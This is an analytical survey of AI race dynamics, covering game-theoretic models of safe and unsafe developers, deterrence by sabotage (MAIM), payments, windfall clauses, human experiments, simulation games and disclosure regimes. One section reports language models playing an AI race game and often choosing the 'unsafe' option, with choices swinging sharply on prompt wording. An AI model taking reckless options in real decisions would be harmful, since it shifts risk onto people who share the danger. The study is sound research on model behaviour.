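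Under the bluntest conditional promise in the same paper, a firm keeps to the safe pace as long as its rival does and races forever after any breach. At moderate levels of danger, this promise sustains restraint if and only if each firm earns at least as much from permanent pacing as from permanent racing at every level of capability they will pass through. The threat is believable there because a firm does best to race when its rival is racing. At higher levels of danger it isn't believable, because a firm would ruin itself by carrying it out, but in the model the firms can then sustain the safe pace without the threat.

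### Races between safe and unsafe developers

In models by the computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors, developers mostly copy whoever is doing well, rather than calculating perfectly as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which pairs of teams race over a number of rounds. A safe team pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, *s*. The two share each round's earnings in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A team that is always unsafe suffers a disaster with probability *p* and then loses everything. In each round it may also be found out and lose that round's earnings.

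In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the earnings along the way. Two teams split the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe teams reach it *s* times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. The teams therefore do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when (1 − *p*)*s* < 1, or equivalently *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

That isn't enough for safe conduct to spread. A safe team wins half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one. Its total is three times the safe team's, and it wins prizes at *s* times the rate. Teams therefore tend to copy safe conduct only if the risk of disaster, *p*, is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, safety is better for the teams as a group once the risk passes 33 per cent, but it spreads only above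 78 per cent. Han and his co-authors call the range between these figures the dilemma zone.

Some teams in the model start safe and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it achieves nothing in a short race, because the unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and the copying team then matches its speed without catching up. People behave this way in the laboratory, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in the same game.

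The chance of being found out matters only if exposure costs about as much as cheating gains. In the settings that Han and his co-authors use for a short race, the prize averages 100 points per round, while exposure costs at most 4. Even frequent exposure barely registers. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a point per round, and exposure becomes a real deterrent. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) spell out the payoffs in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, and from these one can work out how high the risk of disaster must be before safe conduct spreads in a long race:

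| Chance of exposure per round | Disaster risk above which safety spreads |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | Any |

The prospect of a scandal that costs a company three months' sales could therefore keep it honest in an ordinary market but not deter it from seeking lasting dominance.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed the teams in networks. This changed little when every team had the same number of rivals, but unsafe conduct became much rarer when a few teams had far more rivals than the rest. That suggests regulators might concentrate on a few influential developers. But the simulations had at least 100 teams, and only a handful of teams develop frontier AI, so this result may not apply to them.

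### When sanctions and rewards backfire

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues let safe teams slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed. A real company might do this by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research. In the dilemma zone, such sanctions reduce unsafe conduct even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. If they are strong enough to halt both teams, safe conduct prevails throughout the zone. Below the zone, where the risk of disaster is low, sanctions that slow the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress risk-taking that would have left the teams better off on average. The paper calls this over-regulation.

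A safe team can instead reward another safe team by speeding it up, again slowing itself in the process. If the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses, rewarding teams can compete with unsafe ones at lower levels of risk. With *s* at 1.5, a reward that adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's lowers the threshold from 78 to 44 per cent. Rewards don't discourage useful risk-taking below the dilemma zone. But a safe team that accepts rewards and never gives any always does better than one that gives them, so givers remain rare. Across most of the zone, sanctions work at least as well. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. In their model, rewards make safe teams faster, which is quite different from paying a team to slow down.

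*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an AI development race in which two teams each decide beforehand whether to promise safe conduct. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it. A team that then breaks it faces a sanction, but a team that refuses to promise faces none, however unsafe its conduct.

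At low risk, teams that openly refuse to commit come to dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful teams commit, keep their word and punish partners that don't. At still higher risk, teams behave safely without any commitment. Refusing to commit gives no advantage in the dilemma zone because committing teams race against any team that refuses, so the refuser can't exploit them.

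Weak punishment undermines this. If a sanction slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some teams promise safety, break the promise and survive in the population. Han and his co-authors suggest making breaches count against a team's public reputation. Their results change little when an outside institution imposes the penalties, although smaller penalties again achieve less in the dilemma zone.

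The idea of over-regulation deserves more caution, because in all these models the collectively better outcome is the one with the higher average payoff for the teams. A disaster harms the unsafe team or, in an extension of the 2019 paper, the other racers too. The models leave out everyone else's losses, but a gamble worth taking for the developers may be terrible for people who share the danger and get none of the prize.

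### Threatening to disable a rival's project

States have a harsher sanction available, which is to disable a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI vastly stronger than its own, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. Because states would expect this, none would start such a project. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

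An attack could begin with covert sabotage or a cyberattack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how attacks could escalate to tampering with models and then to destroying data centres or the chip supply chain, and says states may drift into a regime of mutual sabotage by default. The regime's stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to prepare by agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance, building large data centres far from cities, and giving each other enough transparency to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary use of AI.

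A rough calculation shows what the threat depends on. Let *q* be the chance that a rival's project would give it dominance, *L* the loss to the threatening state if it does, *r* the chance that an attack would stop it, and *K* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking makes sense if *qrL* is greater than *K*. The numbers in this table are invented, with *L* set at 100:

| Type of attack | Chance of success | Cost | Attack makes sense if *q* exceeds |
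|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on an ordinary project | 80% | 8 | 10% |
| Cyberattack on a well-defended project | 20% | 8 | 40% |
| Missile strike | 80% | 48 | 60% |

Good computer security weakens the deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. One reason, shown in the table, is that the attacker would wait until its rival was close to success and then have only a violent option left. Yet developers have good reasons to defend their systems, including keeping dangerous models away from criminals.

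Detection is a second difficulty. A state can watch for a giant data centre, but it may miss a better training method that gets more out of existing chips. A defender of MAIM can reply that deterrence needs only a substantial chance of discovery, because a government must consider what it stands to lose before starting an expensive project. A large project also employs many people, any of whom could talk to a foreign intelligence service. This reply is convincing for a programme lasting several years, but much less so for a breakthrough that takes a few weeks.

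The threshold is harder still, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas *q* rises a little with each new model. A state can advance in small steps, none of them large enough for its rival to fight over. Two governments may also estimate *q* very differently, so one may consider a project routine while the other is preparing to destroy it. States could narrow this disagreement by agreeing on a more visible line, such as letting AI systems run AI research without human supervision. Somebody inside the project would still have to be able to tell when a developer had crossed that line.

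Threats also carry a risk of escalation. A state whose data centre is destroyed might retaliate against power stations, and the exchange might not stop there. Schelling's answer to this problem in the nuclear case was that a threat can deter even if nobody would deliberately carry it out in full, as long as the first steps create a risk that events will get out of control. This makes the threat more believable by increasing the danger, so it is a poor strategy if false alarms are common.

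Deterrence also requires a promise, because a state has reason to stop only if it believes that stopping will spare it from attack. The United States failed to give Iraq that assurance in the 1990s. For AI, the rival would have to believe that the state making the threat was also holding back, not just disabling its competitors while its own companies continued. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if both sides believe this, mutual deterrence slows them both down, whereas ordinary racing speeds them both up.

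### Paying a rival to hold back

A payment avoids these dangers, but it costs more when the recipient can break the deal in secret. The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published model. A payer gives a rival *p* in each period that the rival appears to restrain itself. If the rival takes the money and races in secret, it gains *g* per period. The payer catches it with probability *d* in each period and then stops paying permanently, after which the rival races openly and still gains *g*. The rival values a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now.

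One period of secret racing is worth *g*. With chance *d*, it also costs the rival the difference between *p* and *g* in every later period, a stream worth δ(*p* − *g*)/(1 − δ) today. Honest restraint is at least as good as cheating if

δ*d*(*p* − *g*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *g*[1 + (1 − δ)/(δ*d*)]

The payment must always exceed *g*, since that is what the rival gives up. How much more it must be depends on the payer's monitoring and the rival's patience:

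| Weight on the next period (δ) | Chance of detection (*d*) | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.22*g* |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.11*g* |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 6.56*g* |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11*g* |

With good monitoring, the payer has to offer about a fifth more than the gain the rival forgoes. With a 2 per cent chance of detection, it has to offer more than six times that gain. The last row represents a short race. If there is an even chance in each period that someone will win and make further payments worthless, even a perfectly patient rival can't give the next period a weight above 0.5, and restraint costs 11 times what racing would earn. Spending on detection can therefore greatly reduce the cost of restraint. If no affordable monitoring exists and the race is nearly over, payment probably won't work.

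Payers may also try to free-ride on one another. Suppose that *g* is 1, restraint costs 2.11 per period, and three governments would each gain 1.2 from it. Their combined gain of 3.6 exceeds the cost, but none would pay the full amount alone, and each would prefer that the other two pay. The rewarding teams in Han's model lose out to their safe neighbours for the same reason. The governments could agree that nobody pays unless all three do. Each would then pay about 0.70 for a benefit of 1.2, and any government that dropped out would end the arrangement and lose that benefit.

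Companies and states have an incentive to exaggerate how profitable racing would be for them, because the price rises in proportion to *g*. An actor that never meant to race can collect money by sounding eager, and one with a modest programme can expand it before the negotiations. Paying actors only to surrender something hard to fake, such as chips they already owned on a past date, would discourage new threats. But it would still reward whoever had raced hardest before that date, and the cash might help recipients buy the means to race later.

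### Sharing the winner's profits

A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to donate a large part of any extreme profits, which reduces the prize for winning the race. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 so that the public would share in those profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* whether it would also make the race safer. They added it to the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, where the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to full safety.

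If the winner gives away most of its profits, losing becomes less bad relative to winning. A pledge of share τ multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*), where *w* measures how much a company dislikes a donation, from 0 if it is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The leader can then choose more safety without giving its rival a reason to undercut it.

The following figures come from applying the paper's formulas to two companies with publicly known capabilities of up to 2. Enmity is 0.5 and *w* is 0.4, so a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to the companies.

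| Share of profits pledged | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff per company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 4% | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

A complete pledge removes the risk of disaster and leaves both companies slightly better off on average. Half a pledge gains them essentially nothing, because they give up profits without becoming fully safe. The incentive to join grows with enmity and the number of competitors, since a company has more to gain from safety when the race is more dangerous. Bova and colleagues make the clause binding only if every competitor joins, so that no company can benefit from this safety without signing.

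They also argue that companies will rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead, but this claim is much too strong. A pledge of 71 per cent does help a leader with a lead of 0.2, letting it be fully safe and raising its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.71. But a leader whose lead is at least as large as enmity would be fully safe anyway, so the clause only costs it money. In the table's example, this happens in 56 per cent of races. Under a complete pledge, such a leader would get 0.6 by staying and 1 by leaving.

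The winner may also be able to ignore its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with extreme profits could become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Han and colleagues consider the legal mechanisms behind the clause a disadvantage compared with their safety commitments, which ordinary contracts could enforce. It is still an open question whether sharing profits would reduce competitive pressure in practice, according to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research in this area. The model assumes that companies are racing for profits they could give away. A government that wants military superiority, or a founder who wants to be first, would keep most of what they were racing for after donating the money.

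## Experiments on racing, promises and payments

The formal models assume that players either calculate perfectly or copy whoever is doing well. Experiments use real people instead. In a laboratory game, participants make choices for small sums of money under rules the experimenter enforces. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. Both methods are good at isolating a cause, because ideally only one thing differs between the groups. Applying the results to a government or a company with billions of dollars at stake is much harder.

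### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned Han's race model into a game for people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round both players simultaneously chose to develop their technology safely, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafely, which moved them forward 1.5. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race averaged about nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

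Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. Two safe players got 1 point each and two unsafe players got 2 each. When only one player was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6. Unsafe play carried a risk of losing everything, but only for a player who won or tied. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had been unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

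These rules imply the following average earnings, in points, for players who stick to one kind of move throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 per cent, unsafe play earns more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, players who had to choose either safe or unsafe play for the whole race would be in a stag hunt.

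Participants made unsafe moves 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Domingos and Han had predicted, in a plan they registered before collecting the data, that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, but the rate was the same at both. They had also expected people's appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played, but it didn't.

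One reason may be that a single unsafe move carries little risk even when the maximum risk is high. In a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe, a player who is unsafe just once wins by half a step. At the highest risk setting, this player has only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything and can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. If the rival responds with one unsafe move, the race is level again and each can expect about 54. The temptation therefore depends on whether the rival can respond before the race ends, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

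Even the evidence for the drop from 64 to 56 per cent is weak. Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent risk setting after seeing their first results, and ran it with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of that group but only 23 per cent of the group playing at 60 per cent risk. The differences between risk levels were not statistically significant in an analysis of later rounds that allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

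The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would make an unsafe move more than doubled if the rival had just made one, whereas the player's own last move predicted little. Players who opened with an unsafe move also tended to take more risks later. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't prove that one move caused the next. Most of the variation between moves remains unexplained.

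The claim about falling behind in the paper's title has weaker support than the finding about rivals. Being behind was associated with more unsafe play only when both players had just played safely, and that result is statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Among players who had just played unsafely, the estimates suggest that leaders took slightly more risk than players who were behind.

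The results of this game are discouraging for anyone hoping to govern AI by disclosure. After every round, players could see their rival's move, position and accumulated risk, which is far more than AI developers know about one another, yet most moves were unsafe. Players tended to copy their rival's last move, so visibility may have spread unsafe conduct as easily as safe conduct.

But the players could not talk or make pledges, and could punish a cheat only by being unsafe in return. One player's disaster also could not hurt anyone else, because the loser of a race kept its earnings and the game included no public. People might take more care if a mistake could hurt others, or they might decide, like the players in Tan's "suicide region", that a rival would cause the disaster anyway.

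### Language models in the same race

Companies are beginning to let language models make decisions, and researchers are tempted to use models as cheap substitutes for human participants. *Humans Are More Diverse*, whose authors include Domingos and Han, is relevant to both practices. The team gave the rules of the race to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and had each model play against a copy of itself. For five of the models, the paper reports how often they were unsafe at each level of risk, based on 20 players per level. The human figures in this table leave out the first round.

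| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | People | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Google's three models made safe moves more often as the risk rose. OpenAI's two models showed no such trend, and GPT-5 nano made mostly safe moves whatever the risk. Over the first five rounds, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe in 22 per cent of moves and Claude Opus 5 in 33 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people.

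Opus 5 chose the unsafe option on almost every move at low risk and on hardly any at high risk. According to the earnings table above, this is the best strategy for a player who expects its rival to reason exactly as it does. That assumption is fair when the rival is a copy, but it would be dangerous against another company's model or a person.

An AI model can match people's average unsafe rate and still play very differently. GPT-5.4 nano's unsafe rate was 54 per cent over the first five rounds, close to the human rate. But when the team trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano. The team also sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano's races fell into three. A policymaker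 who tested an agreement on simulated companies like these would see little of the variety real companies might show.

It isn't clear that the seven models understood the game. The team examined one small model in detail, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent. Qwen was not one of the seven, so its scores can't be applied to them. The scores do show that a model can return plausible moves without keeping track of the race.

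Wording also mattered. In one test, the team replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the game with different stories. The story affected play only when P stood for safe, although the game was identical.

The models' play changed most with their instructions. A sentence in the prompt described how willing the company's executive was to gamble, and changing it from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured appetite for risk made almost no difference. If a developer lets AI agents run part of its research, an inspector who examines the model but not its instructions may therefore learn little about how carefully the agents will behave.

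The team also let three, four and five copies of OpenAI's models race one another. GPT-5 nano's unsafe rate was 16 per cent with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. These results give no sign that each extra competitor makes a race more dangerous, but the payoffs and prompt length changed with the number of players, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races. Most of the models were small, inexpensive versions, not the systems that a frontier developer would trust with an important decision.

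### Promises when the danger point is uncertain

Players in the AI race game could not make promises, but economists studying climate change have tested promises in games where a group must prevent a shared disaster. Each player receives some money and decides how much to contribute. Everyone suffers a large loss unless the group's total reaches a threshold.

Suppose ten players must contribute 100 units in total to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 15, and each unit costs its contributor 1. If everyone has promised 10 units and the others keep their word, a player who withholds one unit saves 1 but loses 15, so keeping the promise is best. If nobody else contributes, a lone player can't prevent the disaster and does best to contribute nothing. A known threshold therefore turns the problem into a stag hunt, in which promises can help because players learn from them what to expect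 of one another.

Now suppose that the threshold could lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units, with equal probability. Within that range, withholding one unit raises the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. The player who withholds it saves 1 unit and loses 0.15 on average. The ten players together lose 1.5 on average, so the group is worse off, but each player is tempted to let the others contribute, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

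The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). When players knew the threshold, fear of crossing it made collective action "virtually assured", even when they didn't know how large the loss would be. In the example above, a loss that might be anything from 10 to 20 still averages 15, so a player close to a known threshold has the same reason to pay. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was.

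There should be a dividing line between these outcomes. In the example, it falls at a range of 15 units, where withholding one unit costs a player exactly as much as it saves. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty was just below such a line and fail when it was just above, and their results strongly supported this. A modest improvement in scientific knowledge can therefore matter a great deal, but mainly when it brings uncertainty below the line.

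Better warnings might provide that improvement. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* tested signals that reduced players' uncertainty about where the threshold was. A signal that narrowed the uncertainty to within 10 per cent of the threshold improved cooperation, though not reliably, while one that narrowed it only to within 30 per cent did not. According to the paper's review of earlier experiments, an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold.

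These experiments are discouraging for AI, because nobody knows at what level of capability a model would become uncontrollable. Developers can agree on a limit, such as a score on a test of a model's ability to build weapons, but a company that slightly exceeds it has no particular reason to expect disaster, since the limit isn't a known danger point. Tests that predicted danger accurately could do more for cooperation than further argument about how bad a disaster would be.

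In the climate games, only the total counts, so one generous player can make up for another's shortfall. But if a single developer can cause an AI catastrophe, extra caution by others won't compensate for its recklessness. That makes trust harder to establish, but it also means each developer knows its own conduct could decide the outcome.

Uncertainty about the threshold also made players' promises less reliable. In many of these games, players first proposed a target for the group, then pledged an amount and finally contributed. When they knew the threshold, they had a good reason to keep their promises, and the three figures were closely related. When they didn't know it, pledges fell below proposals and contributions fell below pledges.

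In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg went on to test the system on which the Paris climate agreement relies, in which each party sets its own target and the others review its performance, without penalties. The prospect of review led groups to set higher targets and players to pledge more, but it had little effect on what they contributed.

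Students who will never meet again may care less about a bad review than a company that needs customers and staff. But a company has much more to gain from breaking its word, and can hire people to justify doing so. The experiment is a reason to measure AI companies' conduct separately from their promises, and to be suspicious of any reform whose first result is more ambitious promises.

The pledges in these games cost nothing to make. The political scientist Kai Quek compares ways to make a pledge costly in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). He adds installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two mechanisms, tying hands and sinking costs. With installment costs, an actor commits now to a series of future payments that it must make whatever it does. For example, a developer might sign a five-year contract to fund outside inspectors. With reducible costs, an actor pays now but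 can recover part of the cost through its later actions. A developer might build a large safety-testing centre that pays for itself only if the company keeps testing its models thoroughly.

Installment costs have the same weakness as sunk costs, because a bluffer and a sincere developer pay the same amount. Reducible costs are more promising for restraint, since the developer loses more by breaking its word than by keeping it. An experiment on such signals can show whether observers believe them, but whether observers should believe them depends on how much the sender would gain by cheating. In an AI race, that gain could be far larger than the cost of any inspection contract.

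### Paying each other to cooperate

Payments change the incentives directly. Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, had players start by offering to pay each other for cooperating. Because both players could make offers, neither had to fund a one-sided bribe.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing earns a player 1 point more than restraint, whatever the rival does. Suppose player A promises to pay player B 1.1 points if B shows restraint, and B makes the same promise to A. Each player now earns 0.1 points more from restraint than from racing. If both show restraint, the payments cancel out and each keeps the full 3 points, so in theory two rivals can pay each other for restraint at no net cost.

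Andreoni and Varian found "encouraging" support for the arrangement, but also some evidence that participants' tastes for cooperation and equity affected how it worked. People may resent a stingy offer, or cooperate without being paid because they think it right.

Gary Charness, Guillaume Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin studied games in which payments left more room for mistrust in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game* (2007). Suppose a player who restrains alone gets −1 instead of 0, and each player offers the other 1.5 for restraint. If the rival restrains, restraint is worth 4.5 and racing 4, before the player pays the 1.5 it owes. If the rival races, restraint is worth 0.5 and racing 1. The payments remove the temptation to exploit a cooperative rival, but each player still needs to believe that the rival will cooperate.

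Players in the experiment cooperated much more often when they could offer payments. Pairs cooperated most often when the two offers were equal and large enough, and offers that brought the players' final earnings closer together led to more cooperation than offers that widened the gap. Equal treatment seems to have given people something obvious to agree on. The United States and China would find this harder, because they value their AI programmes differently.

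The design of both games removed the hardest problem, which is making sure that players keep their agreements. Offers were binding, the computer or the experimenter could always detect whether a player had cooperated, and the money changed hands automatically. If players had been free to keep their money after the game, an offer would have been just another promise. If they could have cheated undetected, payments would have had to be much larger, as the calculation in the previous section shows.

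A bank or another government could make payments between two AI rivals believable by holding the money, but it still couldn't tell whether a secret training run was under way. The experiments are good evidence that people will use mutual payments when somebody reliable enforces them, but they provide very little evidence about payments between actors who have to enforce the deal themselves.

### What the public would punish

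A promise may also bind a leader because voters dislike seeing it broken. Michael Tomz tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by asking more than a thousand American adults about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president said America would stay out, and it did. In the other, he threatened to drive out the invader and then did nothing. The outcome for the neighbour was the same in both, but disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat.

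Tomz's president faced a substantial penalty for breaking a verbal threat to fight. But a leader who abandons AI restraint would be breaking a promise to hold back, and could tell voters that he was doing so to protect them from a rival. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that people penalized a president less if he explained his retreat by pointing to new information. In an AI race, a leader will nearly always have some new report about the other side's progress to cite.

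Norms against particular weapons might be sturdier than respect for a leader's word, but public support for them can still depend on how well the weapons work. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the best-known of these norms, the one against using nuclear weapons, in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria, and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear weapons. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options had the same chance of success, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

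Many Americans, then, supported the norm until it required a large sacrifice. Those who still objected to a nuclear strike did so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that others might use against the United States or its allies. This concern about reciprocity would apply to AI only if people expected the rival to show restraint in return.

Pollsters have mostly asked an easier question about AI. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, found that 80 per cent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The question mentioned slower development but not a foreign rival who might use the time to get ahead. The nuclear results suggest that support could fall sharply if the question included such a rival.

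A better test would ask Americans and Chinese people the same question, and tell a random half of each group that the other country had agreed to slow down. If support for restraint depended heavily on that information, a government that slowed down alone could not count on its voters for long. But an imaginary scenario measures what people say when they have nothing to lose. Voters may not punish a broken AI promise in an election decided by jobs and prices, and China's leaders don't face competitive elections at all.

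### Simulated crises

Laboratory games allow two or three moves, while a real government can negotiate, spy, impose export controls or go to war. Simulation games give players this freedom by asking them to act as presidents, ministers and chief executives. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, with almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represent the United States, China and technology companies, and all try to develop AI that would radically transform the world.

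A race between companies usually developed. Firms stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally, a gap between words and conduct that also appeared in the climate experiments. Companies tended to side with their own country. Governments made policy slowly and in reaction to events, and American elections disrupted long-term plans.

The theft of model weights, or of the secret methods behind them, was one of the most common events in the games. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which gave several powers dangerous systems at once. When one bloc seemed likely to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of similar sabotage to deter a race, but in the games the threat often failed to do so, and the attack came at the end of the race.

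Teams did agree to slow down, usually after governments had partnered with companies or taken control of them. Even then, deception was common and trust was hard to build. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made relations between the teams less stable. Outcomes that the facilitators considered good almost always required rivals to coordinate.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to a good result. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race if such an agreement were in place. This guarantee is a side-payment made in security instead of money. It reduces the gain from racing, because a country that comes second doesn't have to fear for its survival. But the guarantee has to remain believable after one side becomes much stronger,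 and Intelligence Rising players had no better way to ensure that than real governments do.

This evidence is weak. An interviewer collected the lessons from three senior facilitators, who were recalling games they had run over nearly four years. They may have remembered crises better than dull sessions in which cooperation worked. The 43 games also shared a design and a small group of facilitators, so they aren't independent tests.

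The game's design also partly determines the result. Intelligence Rising focuses on race-like conditions, and one of its purposes is to make participants aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Players who expect a dangerous race and are given roles with conflicting goals will probably produce one. They also don't face the consequences of a war they start just before the session ends.

Such games are more useful for finding problems than for estimating how often they occur. A negotiator planning an AI agreement might never have considered that a company would steal weights from its own ally, but could discover the possibility in an afternoon by watching a team do it. To learn whether inspections reduce that kind of cheating, organisers would have to run many sessions, include inspections in a random half of them, record every move and have people judge the results without knowing which version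 they were watching.

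## Statistical studies of disclosure and public rating

In the laboratory games, players could see each other's moves, but only a player's rival could respond to them. Published information can also reach investors, customers and officials, some of whom have power over the actor it describes. When nobody can compel a change in conduct, disclosure can bring one about only if someone publishes the information, a reader understands it and acts on it, and the actor then loses more from that response than it gains from the conduct.

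A disclosure affects sales only if customers understand it and act on it, and its effect shrinks at each step. Suppose a report criticises an AI developer's safety practice. Customers that provide half of the developer's sales understand the report, a fifth of them act on it, and those that act move a quarter of their spending elsewhere. The developer loses 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 2.5 per cent of its sales. It would lose four times as much if a single customer that provides a tenth of its sales cancelled its contract, so who reads a disclosure can matter more than how many people read it.

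### Banks and the money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its standards aren't legally binding. Since 2010 it has regularly published lists of countries with weak controls. Most of these countries are on the "grey list", which means they have promised to fix the problems under closer monitoring.

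The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks supply the missing penalty. Regulators require banks to check risky customers more closely and fine banks that don't, and banks use a customer's country as a convenient sign of risk. Payments to a listed country become slower and more expensive, so its own banks press the government to reform. Morse calls this market enforcement and expects it to work when the rater is credible and the rated countries compete for capital.

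In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse reported that almost all listed countries had adopted a strong law against terrorist financing within 60 months, compared with about 25 per cent of unlisted countries. The task force doesn't choose countries at random, so this gap could partly reflect which countries it listed. But in 2009 none of the countries that it went on to list had such a law, while about a fifth of the others did. It is hard to see why the countries that started behind would have overtaken the rest without the list.

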